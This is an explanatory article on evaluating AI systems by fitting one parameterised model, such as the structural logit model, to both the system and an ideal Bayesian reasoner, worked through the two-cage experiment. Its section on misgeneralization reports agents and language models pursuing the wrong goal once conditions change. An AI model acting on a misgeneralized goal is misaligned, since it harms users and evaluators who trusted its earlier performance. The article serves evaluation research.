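# Comparing AI systems with ideal reasoners by fitting one model to both

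## What it means to compare reasoners by fitted parameters

An evaluator who wants to know how an AI system reaches its answers, as well as how many it gets right, can fit a mathematical model to the system's choices and compare the result with an ideal reasoner. An ideal reasoner is a theoretical agent that performs a stated task as well as the available information allows. The evaluator records the system's choices over many trials, writes down a model that could have produced them, and estimates the model's parameters, such as how much weight the system gives to one kind of evidence or how often it chooses at random. There are usually only a handful of these parameters, and they describe the system's behaviour. They are separate from the billions of parameters inside a neural network, which the evaluator doesn't need to see. The method comes from research on human vision, memory and economic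 choice, and researchers have recently applied it to language models.

### Two agents with the same score

A simple bingo-cage experiment, published by the economists Mahmoud El-Gamal and David Grether in 1995, shows what the method adds. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, reanalysed its data and gave similar problems to several versions of ChatGPT. Two thirds of the balls in cage A carry the letter N, compared with half in cage B. A random device picks one cage out of sight. The participant knows the chance that it picks A, which is one third, one half or two thirds. The experimenter then draws six balls from the chosen cage, putting each one back, and asks which cage they came from.

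Suppose the three chances come up equally often. Because six balls are weak evidence, an ideal reasoner names the right cage on only 69.8 percent of trials, the highest rate possible. A noisy agent works out the best answer every time, but on 15 percent of trials it answers by coin toss instead. A prior-blind agent never tosses a coin, but it ignores how likely each cage was to start with and names A whenever four or more of the six balls are Ns. Both agents are right on 66.8 percent of trials.

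A score compares outputs, and these two agents score the same. Dividing by the ideal reasoner's score gives 96 percent for both, which sounds close to perfect for an agent that discards one of its two sources of information. Counting how often each agent agrees with the ideal reasoner gives different figures, 92.5 and 83 percent, but that gap is a poor guide to how much their errors lower their scores. The prior-blind agent departs from the ideal only on close calls, where the wrong cage is nearly as likely as the right one, while the noisy agent also makes errors on easy cases. Mu and colleagues object to the agreement count for the same reason, noting that two participants can agree with the ideal equally often and still differ in expected winnings.

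Comparing reasoners by fitted parameters means comparing the rules that produce their outputs. Two numbers are enough to describe each rule here, the weight the agent gives to the starting chances and how often it tosses a coin. The noisy agent gives the starting chances full weight and tosses a coin 15 percent of the time, while the prior-blind agent gives them no weight and never tosses a coin.

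The difference starts to matter when the conditions change. If the device picks cage A only one time in ten, even six Ns out of six don't make A the better bet, so the ideal reasoner always names B and is right 90 percent of the time. The noisy agent is right 84 percent of the time. The prior-blind agent is right 66 percent of the time, about as often as before, though the task is now much easier. An evaluator could have calculated these figures in advance from the weights and the coin-tossing rates, but would have had no reason to expect the agents' scores to diverge from the original scores alone.

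### Bayes' rule, likelihood and estimation

The ideal reasoner in the cage task follows Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable one hypothesis was relative to another before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) give a medical example. A disease affects 2 percent of people, and a test comes back positive for 96 percent of those who have it and 8 percent of those who do not. The prior odds are 2 to 98 and the likelihood ratio is 96 to 8, or 12, so the posterior odds after a positive result are about 0.24 to 1, a probability of about 20 percent. Someone who ignores the prior odds treats 12 to 1 as the posterior odds and arrives at 92 percent.

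In the cage example, four Ns in six draws are 1.4 times as probable from A as from B. If the device had a one-in-three chance of picking A, the prior odds of A are 0.5. Multiplying these by 1.4 gives posterior odds of 0.7, so B is the better answer. The agent that ignores the prior uses only the 1.4 and answers A. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, in which each term can have its own weight. The "structural logit model" of Mu and colleagues uses this weighted sum, and an ideal reasoner has both weights equal to one.

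To estimate such a weight, the evaluator needs to measure how well each candidate value fits the agent's choices. The usual measure is the likelihood, which is the probability that the model, set to that value, would have produced exactly the recorded choices. The evaluator uses the agent's choices as evidence about the agent, just as the agent uses balls as evidence about cages.

We first estimate g, the rate of coin-tossing. A tossed coin gives the worse answer half the time, so the agent departs from the ideal with probability g/2 on each trial. If an agent matches the ideal reasoner on 37 trials out of 40, the likelihood of g is (1 − g/2)³⁷ × (g/2)³. The likelihood is highest at g = 0.15, the maximum likelihood estimate, where it is about 63 times as high as at g = 0.5.

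The weight on the prior odds works the same way, except that most trials are useless for it because the ideal rule and the prior-blind rule lead to the same choice of cage. The informative trials are those like the one above, with prior odds of 0.5 and four Ns. Suppose an agent names A on four such trials. If it gave the prior odds full weight and tossed a coin 15 percent of the time, each of those choices would have had a probability of 0.075. If it ignored the prior odds and tossed a coin at the same rate, each would have had a probability of 0.925. The four choices together are therefore about 23,000 times as probable if the agent ignored the prior odds, so a few well-chosen trials can show whether an agent uses them when its total score does not.

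### Where the method comes from

Perception researchers call the ideal reasoner an ideal observer. Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, credits de Vries and Rose with bringing the idea to the study of vision in the 1940s. They calculated that the lowest intensity at which any observer could detect a spot of light against a lit background rises with the square root of the background's intensity. Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, trace the modern form of the theory to work in the 1950s on detecting signals in noise. The analyst specifies how the world generates the data and what counts as success, derives the best decision rule, and compares a real observer's performance with that of the rule.

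People often perform well below an ideal observer, and Geisler thought this was one reason vision researchers had neglected the theory. He considered it a bad reason, because an ideal observer is meant to describe the physical limits on performance, not the person. The gap between a person's performance and the ideal observer's measures the information lost in later stages of processing.

Signal detection theory also supplied an early case of comparing parameters. An observer who has to say whether a faint signal is present may do badly because it has trouble telling signal from noise, or because it says yes too readily. The theory uses one parameter, sensitivity, for the first fault and another, criterion, for the second, and estimates both from the rates of hits and false alarms. Kersten and Mamassian describe a further distinction, close to the one between the two agents at the cages.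 A viewer searching for a pattern in a noisy image can fail to use some of the pixels, or can perform as if the image held extra noise, and experimenters have measured the two losses separately.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, applied this approach to nine language models, asking them to estimate lengths, locations, distances and durations from text or images. One of their fitted models treats each estimate as a weighted average of the stimulus and a prior belief. They then blurred the images, among other changes, and checked whether the weight on the prior increased, as it would in an ideal observer. They found that a model could be accurate without combining sources efficiently. GPT-5 Mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, was close to perfect on text but combined text with images less efficiently than an observer that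 weights each source by its reliability.

Rational analysis carries similar reasoning from perception to memory and thought. It explains behaviour by working out what would be optimal given a goal, an environment and stated limits. The psychologist John R. Anderson developed it, and Anderson (1991), in *Is human cognition adaptive?*, derives predictions from the statistics of the environment and leaves the structure of the mind largely out of it. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, list his six steps:

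1. Goals: state exactly what the system is trying to achieve.
2. Environment: build a formal model of the surroundings to which the system has adapted.
3. Computational limitations: assume as little as possible about them.
4. Optimization: derive the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Data: check the predictions against the evidence.
6. Iteration: refine the theory and go round again.

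Anderson's account of forgetting illustrates these steps. The goal is to retrieve what is relevant. The environment determines p, the probability that a given memory will be needed, which depends on how recently and how often it was needed before. The only limitation assumed is that memory searches items one at a time, each taking a fixed effort C. If retrieving the right item brings a gain G, the best policy is to stop searching once pG falls below C. With a suitable model of how needs recur, the chance of recall should fall as a power of the time elapsed, steeply at first and then more slowly. On this account, a well-adapted memory would forget gradually, so gradual forgetting need not be a fault in storage.

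An evaluator of AI systems has to handle the sixth step with care. Revising the assumed goal until people look optimal may teach a psychologist what people are trying to do, but an evaluator who does the same for an AI system gives up the fixed standard that the comparison depends on. Chater and Oaksford also point out that good solutions need not resemble the best one. For example, two routes through a set of cities can both be nearly as short as the shortest route but have little in common with it or with each other. A score close to the ideal is therefore weak evidence that a system uses a method similar to the ideal reasoner's.

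Neither tradition guarantees that a number estimated under one set of conditions will hold under another. Economists had to face that problem because governments want forecasts for policies that nobody has tried. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits the Cowles Commission, a research group founded to bring mathematics into economics, with the idea of a structural parameter, one that stays the same when the policy changes. In the experiment with the cages, El-Gamal and Grether described each participant by three cutoffs, one for each starting chance, and the participant names A when the number of Ns exceeds the cutoff. The ideal reasoner's cutoffs are 4, 3 and 2, and the prior-blind agent's are 3, 3 and 3. These numbers describe the choices well, but they include no cutoff for a one-in-ten chance, and Mu and colleagues dropped the cutoff model partly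 for that reason. A weight on the prior odds does give a prediction there, provided the weight stays the same. Economists' experience is a reason for caution about that assumption, since Heckman judged that the structural approach had a mixed record at best and had produced few stable parameters.

### Misgeneralization

The prior-blind agent is a small case of misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves competently on familiar cases but follows a rule that gives wrong results on new ones. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain how this arises in machine learning. Training selects a function by its score on the training data. Two functions can both score well on that data but disagree on other inputs, and which one training produces depends on the learner's built-in tendencies and on chance.

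In one experiment, an agent moved around a grid, earning reward for apples and losing it when monsters caught it. Shields offered protection but earned nothing. Monsters were almost always present during the 25-step training episodes, so an agent would have done well whether it always preferred shields to apples or did so only when monsters were near. In 200-step episodes, the trained agent kept gathering shields instead of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake. Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, made a similar one. The researchers showed it ten worked problems in which it had to ask for two unknown values before calculating. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it still asked, "What's 6?"

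In these cases the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that this can be more dangerous than a loss of ability, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad situations. It is also harder to notice beforehand, because the system appears to work until conditions change.

The conditions do change for deployed AI systems. Developers train language models on curated sets of tasks, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, regard some mismatch with real use as inevitable. Forecasting how models will behave under changed conditions is difficult even when no model is deceptive. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened one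 trait at a time in Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, and measured how the models' other traits shifted. For fine-tuning on example answers, the best predictor of these shifts was the effect of the same fine-tuning on the other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts from a description of the experiment reached about 0.35.

An evaluator who relies on scores may not learn of such a fault until the system fails in use. A fitted parameter could reveal it earlier, as it would have with the cages, but only if the estimate is sound. The trials may leave a parameter unidentified, meaning that different values would have produced the same choices. For example, if both cages were always equally likely at the start, no one could estimate from the trials how much weight the system gives the prior odds. The model may also have the wrong form, and then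 even a precise estimate can describe a process that the system does not follow.

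## Defining the task and the ideal reasoner

To measure how far a system departs from an ideal reasoner, an evaluator must first define the task by specifying the reasoner's goal, the information available to it, the environment it assumes, and the limits on its computation. Changing any of these can change which parameter values count as ideal, so the same behaviour can be an error under one definition of the task and correct under another.

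### Four choices that fix the ideal

In the bingo cage experiment, the ideal reasoner had both weights equal to one and cutoffs of 4, 3 and 2 Ns. Small changes to the task alter these values.

The ideal reasoner's answers depend on its goal. If a correct answer of A earns twice the reward of a correct answer of B, the ideal reasoner should name A whenever the posterior odds of A exceed one half, and its cutoffs fall to 3, 2 and 1. An evaluator who overlooked the rewards would wrongly report a bias towards A.

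The information participants receive matters just as much. Suppose the experimenter stops telling them how likely the device is to pick A. If the three chances still come up equally often, participants can do no better than treat the cages as equally likely, which gives cutoffs of 3, 3 and 3. The prior-blind agent uses these same cutoffs, so its rule is now optimal.

The ideal reasoner also assumes that the six draws are independent. If the experimenter had drawn only three balls and written each result down twice, anyone who treated the record as six separate draws would get the square of the correct likelihood ratio. The ideal weight on the logarithm of that squared ratio would be one half, and an agent with a weight of one would be overconfident.

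Finally, reading the record may take effort. When the cages are equally likely, an agent that reads all six results names the right cage 66.8 percent of the time, and an agent that reads only one does so 58.3 percent of the time. If the effort of reading each result is as bad as losing 2 percent of the prize, the agent that reads one does better overall, so it is sensible for it to ignore the other five rather than read them all.

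### A switch in a sequence of numbers

The assumed environment is easy to get wrong because researchers often don't state it in the task. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from 2024, long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, with no instructions. The first 1,000 numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and then the mean jumped to 700. At each step, the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible next numbers.

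After the switch, the mean of Llama's predictions settled quickly on the new value. Their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. (A token is a unit of text, here a number or a comma.)

The researchers compared this with an ideal observer that assumes all the numbers come from one normal distribution, whose mean and spread it has to learn. Such an observer predicts roughly the average of everything it has seen. When n numbers have arrived since the switch, its predicted mean is:

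(300 × 1,000 + 700 × n) / (1,000 + n)

After 300 new numbers, the prediction has only reached 392, and it takes 7,000 to reach 650. The predicted spread also grows, because one distribution has to cover two clusters. The standard deviation is about 196 after 300 new numbers and peaks at 224 after 1,000.

Llama adapted much faster than the ideal observer. In a fitted model, the difference would probably look like forgetting, since the ideal observer gives every number equal weight and Llama's predictions depended mostly on recent ones. But forgetting is an error only if it was right to assume a stable source. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the source was stable, and it changed. Llama's predictions after the switch were better than the ideal observer's, which is good evidence that the observer was ideal for a different task, one with a stable source.

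An observer that allows for change behaves differently. Suppose it expects a switch once in a thousand numbers, knows that the standard deviation is 100, and thinks the new mean could be anywhere from 0 to 999. After a long run centred on 300, a value of 700 is about 750 times more likely if the mean has just moved than if it hasn't. That brings the odds of a switch to about 3 to 4, and a second 700 raises them to about 1,600 to 1. After that, the observer almost completely disregards the first thousand numbers. Llama may even look slow by comparison, since the observer's predicted spread would be within 5 percent of the true value after ten new numbers. However, the observer has the advantage of knowing the standard deviation from the start.

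Sarfati and colleagues did not report a comparison with an observer of this kind, so their result doesn't show whether Llama adapts too fast, too slowly or about right. They did find that when the source alternated over ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, Llama adapted faster at later switches. An observer that learns how often the source changes could show the same pattern, whereas one that assumes the source never changes would respond less and less as it saw more numbers. Evaluators testing for forgetting could remove the ambiguity by stating in the prompt whether the source can change, and how often.

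### Three ways to find the ideal

For some simple tasks, a formula gives the ideal reasoner's predictions. *BayesBench* (2026) showed language models 100 flips of a coin, one at a time, and recorded the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. Its ideal reasoner starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After n flips with h heads, it predicts heads with probability (1 + h)/(2 + n), so seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 0.67. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, while larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0 or 1.

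A reasoner that expects most coins to be nearly fair needs a different formula, such as (50 + h)/(100 + n), which gives 0.52 after the same ten flips. By that standard, some of the cautious models could be right. The choice of prior matters a lot in tests like this one. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that language models departed from the ideal on coin flips mainly because their priors were miscalibrated, and that their updating was broadly sound.

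A formula is harder to find when the agent makes a series of choices and each one affects what it will know later. Dynamic programming finds the optimum by working backwards from the last choice. Suppose the two cages are equally likely, a correct answer pays $10, and the agent may look at up to two balls for 20 cents each. We start with the decision about the second ball:

- If the first ball was an N, answering at once is worth $5.71 on average and answering after another ball is worth $5.95. The gain of 24 cents is more than the price, so the agent should look.
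- If the first ball was not an N, cage B is the better answer whatever the second ball shows. The second ball is worth nothing, and the agent should answer B.

The procedure then moves back to the first ball, where the agent can expect $5.00 if it answers without looking. If it looks and then follows the plan above, it can expect $5.66 after costs, so it should look. At 30 cents a ball, the best policy is to look once and stop. The same procedure works for longer tasks, such as repeated choices among four buttons with unknown payoffs, but the number of situations to work through grows quickly.

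When there are too many situations to list, researchers can approximate the ideal reasoner by training a neural network to predict well across a very large number of tasks drawn from the assumed environment. The best possible predictor for these tasks applies Bayes' rule with the environment as its prior, so the network gets closer to the ideal reasoner for that environment as its predictions improve. It remains an approximation, so part of any gap between an AI system and the network may be the network's own error. Researchers can check for this error by training the same kind of network on a simpler task that has a known formula and comparing its answers with the formula's.

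### Taking the environment from data

All three methods need an assumed environment, which researchers usually make up. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to derive one from data in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. An ecological prior describes how common different kinds of problem are in the environment where an agent normally learns and acts. To estimate people's ecological prior, the researchers asked a language model to propose realistic prediction problems, such as predicting weight from calories consumed, and then to fill in plausible values.

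This produced about 10,000 problems with one input and one output. About 75 percent of the relationships were linear, 12 percent exponential, 7 percent quadratic and 6 percent periodic. Most of the linear ones sloped upwards and passed near zero. The researchers compared the problems with real datasets, then trained a network on the problems as described above.

They tested the result on an experiment in which people looked at 24 scatter plots and drew the curve they thought lay behind each one. The network's mean squared difference from the human curves was 0.017 within the range of the plotted points and 0.022 beyond it. A network trained on functions from a prior that earlier researchers had designed by hand did worse, at 0.026 and 0.042. Since both networks approximate the optimum for the problems they trained on, the gap between their errors is evidence about which environment people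 are adapted to. People's tendency to expect rising lines that pass near zero is reasonable if most everyday relationships have that shape, even though it looks like a bias under many hand-made priors.

Using this approach to evaluate AI systems would require care, because problems written by a language model may reflect what is common in text as well as what is common in the world. If an evaluator used them to define the ideal for another language model trained on similar text, that ideal could include tendencies the two models share. Comparing the problems with real datasets reduces this risk, but only for the statistics the evaluator chooses to compare.

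### Ideals that charge for computation

An ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory sets a standard that no physical system can meet on hard problems. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as a version of rational analysis in which the agent's own utility function includes a penalty for using cognitive resources. The agent therefore has to decide how much to think as well as what to do. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the value of computation, which guides how much the agent thinks, as the expected improvement in the decision minus the penalty for deliberating. If the 20 cents in the two-ball example represents the effort of reading a result, the value of reading the second one is 4 cents after an N and minus 20 cents otherwise.

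The effort of calculating an answer can also make some randomness optimal. Suppose the evidence makes A 70 percent probable. An agent that works this out and always names A is right 70 percent of the time. A lazier agent names one possibility at random, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and is right 58 percent of the time. If avoiding the full calculation is worth more than 12 percent of the prize, the lazier agent does better overall, and the ideal value of the noise parameter is no longer zero. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) use an argument of this kind in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* to explain why people often choose options in proportion to their probability instead of always choosing the most probable one.

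An evaluator should set the cost independently of the errors it is meant to explain. For a language model, the cost could be based on the price of each token of written reasoning or on a time limit. If the evaluator instead infers the cost from the system's error rate, almost any error rate will be optimal for some value of the cost.

### A rational analysis of in-context learning

In-context learning is a trained network's ability to learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) applied rational analysis to it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, with limits on computation as part of the ideal. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on three kinds of task. One kind, which resembles the cages, used a fixed set of urns, each with its own proportions of several types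 of ball. Each training sequence came from a single urn, and the network had to predict the next ball.

Two Bayesian strategies suit this task. A memorizing predictor assumes the current sequence came from one of the urns used in training and infers which one. A generalizing predictor treats all proportions as possible and relies on the counts in the current sequence, much like the formula for the coin. Memorizing gives better predictions for the training urns, but networks often behave like the generalizing predictor for part of their training.

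Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a compromise between accuracy and simplicity. They model a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, in which the weights are the posterior probabilities of the two strategies given the training data. The log odds in favour of memorizing are:

γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average error on the training tasks is than the generalizing predictor's. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. In theory, each is the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor, and the researchers estimated it by compressing the predictor's code and data. The memorizing predictor is usually more complex because it has to store every urn. Early in training, the complexity term is larger than the accuracy term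 and favours the generalizing predictor. As N grows, the accuracy term can become the larger one, at a point that depends on how many tasks the network trained on.

The model has three free parameters. α controls how quickly the value of additional training falls off, β how heavily complexity counts, and γ the overall strength of the evidence. The researchers estimated them by fitting the model to the outputs of networks saved at various points in 11 training runs, and then predicted outputs in conditions they had left out of the fit. They did not need access to the weights. Across 72 sets of results, with different network widths, prompt lengths and task dimensions, the model explained on average 97 percent of the variance in linear regression, and its predictions agreed with the networks' outputs 92 percent of the time in classification. For the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

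These predictions are very good for so few parameters, but they cover only sequences drawn from the training tasks. Misgeneralization would appear on sequences from new tasks, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to later work. Their settings also allow only two main strategies, probably far fewer than a language model trained on ordinary text has available.

The study also bears on the debate over whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Some researchers had called the generalizing networks non-Bayesian because the memorizing predictor is optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the answer depends on the assumptions used to define the ideal. If the ideal includes a preference for simple solutions, generalizing can be optimal too. The networks' behavior is the same under either definition.

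### The "just-so story" objection

If researchers can choose the goal, the prior and the costs after seeing the behaviour, some combination will make almost any behaviour look ideal, and the word "optimal" may lose its meaning. In 2011, Jones and Love criticised Bayesian psychology for building theories from an analysis of the environment with little regard for how the mind works. The following year, Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that such theories could explain nearly any result.

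One of their examples concerns the prior. Moving objects seem slower when contrast is low, and a Bayesian model explained this by assuming that people expect objects to move slowly and rely on that expectation when they cannot see well. The researchers who proposed the model acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast, and defenders of the approach pointed out that a prior that rises again at high speeds would fit this result too.

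Another example concerns the assumed aim. Football goalkeepers save more penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet most jump early. Researchers concluded that the goalkeepers were behaving optimally, because they also wanted to avoid the embarrassment of standing still. Bowers and Davis replied that if goalkeepers had waited, the researchers could have called that optimal too, by assuming that they only wanted to save penalties.

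It is easy to invent a similar excuse for the overconfident models in *BayesBench*. Their predictions may reflect a prior that every coin lands on one side 95 percent of the time, with either side equally likely to be the favoured one. Under that prior, seeing one more head than tails justifies predicting heads with a probability of about 0.9.

Griffiths and colleagues answered that optimal behaviour is undefined until someone specifies the problem. They treat a Bayesian model as a hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and experiments can refute it like any other hypothesis. Experiments cannot refute the general framework, but Griffiths and colleagues say the same is true of rival frameworks, which have many adjustable parts too. They also point out that researchers can measure priors separately. In one study of everyday predictions, researchers collected real data on the quantities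 involved and derived the model's predictions from those distributions. *The imaginary fundamentalists*, a similar reply to Jones and Love by Chater, Goodman and colleagues, maintains that Bayesian researchers do study environments closely and do compare competing models.

Bowers and Davis (2012) were not persuaded. In *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, they worried that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular prior when a different prior might fit equally well, and that researchers rarely tested serious non-Bayesian alternatives. They said they had never claimed that Bayesian models were more flexible than others. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, a later critique, adds that researchers can select the tasks, as well as the models, that make people look optimal.

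Both sides are partly right, because the strength of the objection depends on the study. It is weak against the cage experiment, where the experimenter tells participants what the cages contain and what the starting chances are, which leaves little to assume. It applies fully to the Llama sequences, because any judgment of the model's speed depends on an environment that nobody specified. It applies partly to the work of Wurgaft and colleagues. They chose their two strategies after seeing how networks behaved, but their fitted parameters also predicted results in conditions outside the fit, which is hard to do with an explanation made up to suit the data.

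Evaluators don't have to show that the system is optimal, so they can avoid much of this dispute by writing down the ideal before collecting any answers. If the environment has to stay unspecified, they can work out several ideals and report how the system compares with each. They can also treat the assumption about the environment as a parameter and estimate, for instance, how often the system seems to expect the source of its numbers to change. Systems that behave as if they expect a switch every 1,000 numbers and every 10 numbers would both adapt quickly to the jump from 300 to 700. They would differ after a single stray 700, when the odds of a switch would be about 3 to 4 for the first system and more than 80 to 1 for the second.

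## Writing one model that contains the ideal and its departures

After defining the ideal reasoner, the evaluator writes a model in which one setting of the parameters produces the ideal and other settings produce common departures from it. Fitting this same model to every agent puts them all on one scale, where the ideal is a known point. The cage task is small enough to show each step in full.

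### The two-cage task

El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, ran the task with 257 students at four colleges in and around Los Angeles. A draw from a third cage, which held balls numbered one to six, decided between cages A and B. To set a prior of one third for cage A, the experimenters announced that a one or a two would select cage A and any other number would select cage B. The students elected a fellow student to inspect the equipment and watch for cheating, which gave the others good reason to believe the announced prior.

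Each student made between 14 and 21 decisions and got no feedback until the end. The lack of feedback makes it more plausible that each student kept to one rule throughout, as a model with fixed parameters requires. Mu and colleagues compared the first third of the trials with the last third and found almost no difference.

Cage A yields an N with probability 2/3 and cage B with probability 1/2, so each extra N among the six balls doubles the odds of A. Lowering the prior on A from one half to one third halves those odds. One more N therefore exactly offsets the lower prior, so the ideal reasoner's cutoffs of 4, 3 and 2 go down in steps of one.

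### From evidence to belief

The structural logit model has two stages. In the first, the agent forms a belief about the cages:

believed log odds of A = b0 + b1 × log likelihood ratio + b2 × log prior odds

The logarithms are natural. The weight on the sample is b1, the weight on the prior is b2, and b0 is a bias towards one cage that depends on neither the sample nor the prior. The model matches Bayes' rule when b0 = 0 and b1 = b2 = 1.

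When b2 is smaller than b1, the agent gives the prior too little weight relative to the sample. Psychologists associate this with the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge where a sample came from by what it resembles. Four Ns in six draws match the proportions of cage A, and three Ns in six match those of cage B, so someone using the heuristic switches from B to A at four Ns whatever the prior. When b2 is larger than b1, the agent is conservative and sticks with the prior even when the sample should change the agent's judgment.

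The absolute sizes of the weights matter as well as their ratio. An agent with both weights at 2 balances the prior and the sample correctly but is too sure of the result, and an agent with both at 0.5 is not sure enough. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports something like the second fault in every language model tested. When the researchers plotted the models' changes in belief against the changes Bayes' rule required, the slope was always below one.

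Researchers can also give the weights to a model as instructions. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) took a similar two-weight rule from Grether's work and tested whether language models could follow it. The larger models changed their inferences as the researchers varied the weights, and overreacted to evidence when one weight was above 1.

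### From belief to choice

In the second stage, the agent turns its belief into an answer. If p is the probability it gives to cage A, then:

probability of naming A = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2p) / σ))

The noise parameter, σ, sets how often the agent names the cage it thinks less likely. The agent almost never does this when σ is close to zero, and every answer is close to a coin toss when σ is very large. A noisy Bayesian is an agent with the ideal weights and a σ above zero.

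The coin-tossing of the first section was equally common on every trial, but under the logit rule errors are frequent when p is near one half and rare when it is near 0 or 1. With σ at 0.2, a noisy Bayesian names the wrong cage 29 percent of the time in a close case, such as four Ns with a prior of one third, and 1.5 percent of the time after six Ns with a prior of two thirds.

Mu and colleagues' full model has a second source of noise, for errors in calculating the belief. Both sources appear in the written reasoning of language models. GPT-4, from 2023, often made arithmetic errors when calculating a posterior. In one answer, GPT-4o, from 2024, calculated the probability of cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459, which is about 0.62, but then named B. Both kinds of noise make answers less predictable, so they are hard to separate when the evaluator sees only the final choices. The structural logit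 model therefore sets the calculation noise to zero and estimates σ alone. Similarly, b0 may represent a mistaken belief in favour of one cage or a habit of naming it, since the choices would look alike.

### One trial under six settings

In the close call from the first section, the prior for cage A is one third and there are four Ns. The log likelihood ratio of 0.340 and the log prior odds of −0.693 add up to −0.353, so the ideal reasoner gives cage A a probability of 0.413. The prior-blind agent uses only the log likelihood ratio and gives cage A a probability of 0.584.

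The table shows these two agents and four others, all with σ at 0.2.

| Agent | b0 | b1 | b2 | Believed probability of A | Chance of naming A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Bayesian | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.413 | 29% |
| Prior-blind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.584 | 70% |
| Conservative | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.260 | 8% |
| Underconfident | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.456 | 39% |
| Overconfident | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.330 | 15% |
| Leaning towards A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.537 | 59% |

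The overconfident agent picks the better cage more often than the noisy Bayesian, even though its belief is less accurate. Noise changes fewer choices when the agent sees a larger difference in value between the two cages, and overconfidence exaggerates that difference. A small σ with modest weights can therefore produce much the same choices as a larger σ with larger weights, which is one reason these parameters can be weakly identified.

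El-Gamal and Grether's students faced this situation 687 times and named A 263 times (38 percent). That is close to the figure for the underconfident agent. It is also what we would expect from a group in which 78 percent were noisy Bayesians and 22 percent were prior-blind. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator needs other trials and a record of who made each choice.

### Why cutoff rules are not structural

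El-Gamal and Grether's cutoff model assumes that each student follows three cutoffs, one for each prior, except on a fixed share of trials, when the student picks a cage at random. Three priors and seven possible counts of N make 21 situations, and there are more than two million ways to assign A or B to them. Only 512 of these are cutoff rules, few enough for a computer to try them all.

The model has cutoffs only for the three priors in the experiment. The evaluator can't work out a cutoff for any other prior from these, because many different weights lead to the same three cutoffs. Without noise or a leaning, an agent has the ideal cutoffs of 4, 3 and 2 as long as b2 is between about 0.51 and 1.49 times b1. An agent whose b2 is 0.6 times b1 therefore matches the ideal reasoner in all 21 situations. But if the prior falls to one in ten and all six balls are Ns, this agent names A, and the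 ideal reasoner names B. El-Gamal and Grether recognised part of this problem, noting that a student could be conservative and still use the ideal cutoffs.

Cutoffs also depend on what is in the cages. In a later experiment at the University of Wisconsin, the two economists used cages with 40 percent Ns in A and 60 percent in B, and drew seven balls. A high count now favours B. With an even prior, five Ns make B about 3.4 times as likely as A, but someone who kept the old cutoff of 3 would name A. The structural logit model includes the contents of the cages through the likelihood ratio, so the same weights can apply to both designs.

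The two models also predict different patterns of errors. If students choose at random on a fixed share of trials, they should depart from the best answer equally often in every situation. Instead, they made more errors when the call was close. With a prior of two thirds, 12 of 268 answers (about 4 percent) were wrong with five Ns, an easy case for A, compared with 146 of 338 (43 percent) with three Ns, a close call.

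This difference has a large effect on fit. Mu and colleagues fitted both models to the 221 students whose data they could still read, assuming they all followed one rule. The cutoff model fit best with the ideal reasoner's cutoffs and random answers on 38 percent of trials. The noisy Bayesian model implies the same cutoffs and has one parameter instead of four, but its log likelihood was higher, at −1,801 compared with −1,952. Without errors, the two models would give the same answer in every situation, so the improvement must come from how they distribute the errors.

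### The likelihood over many trials

To estimate the weights and σ together, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the recorded choices, as before. Two trials are enough to show how this distinguishes agents that look the same on a single trial.

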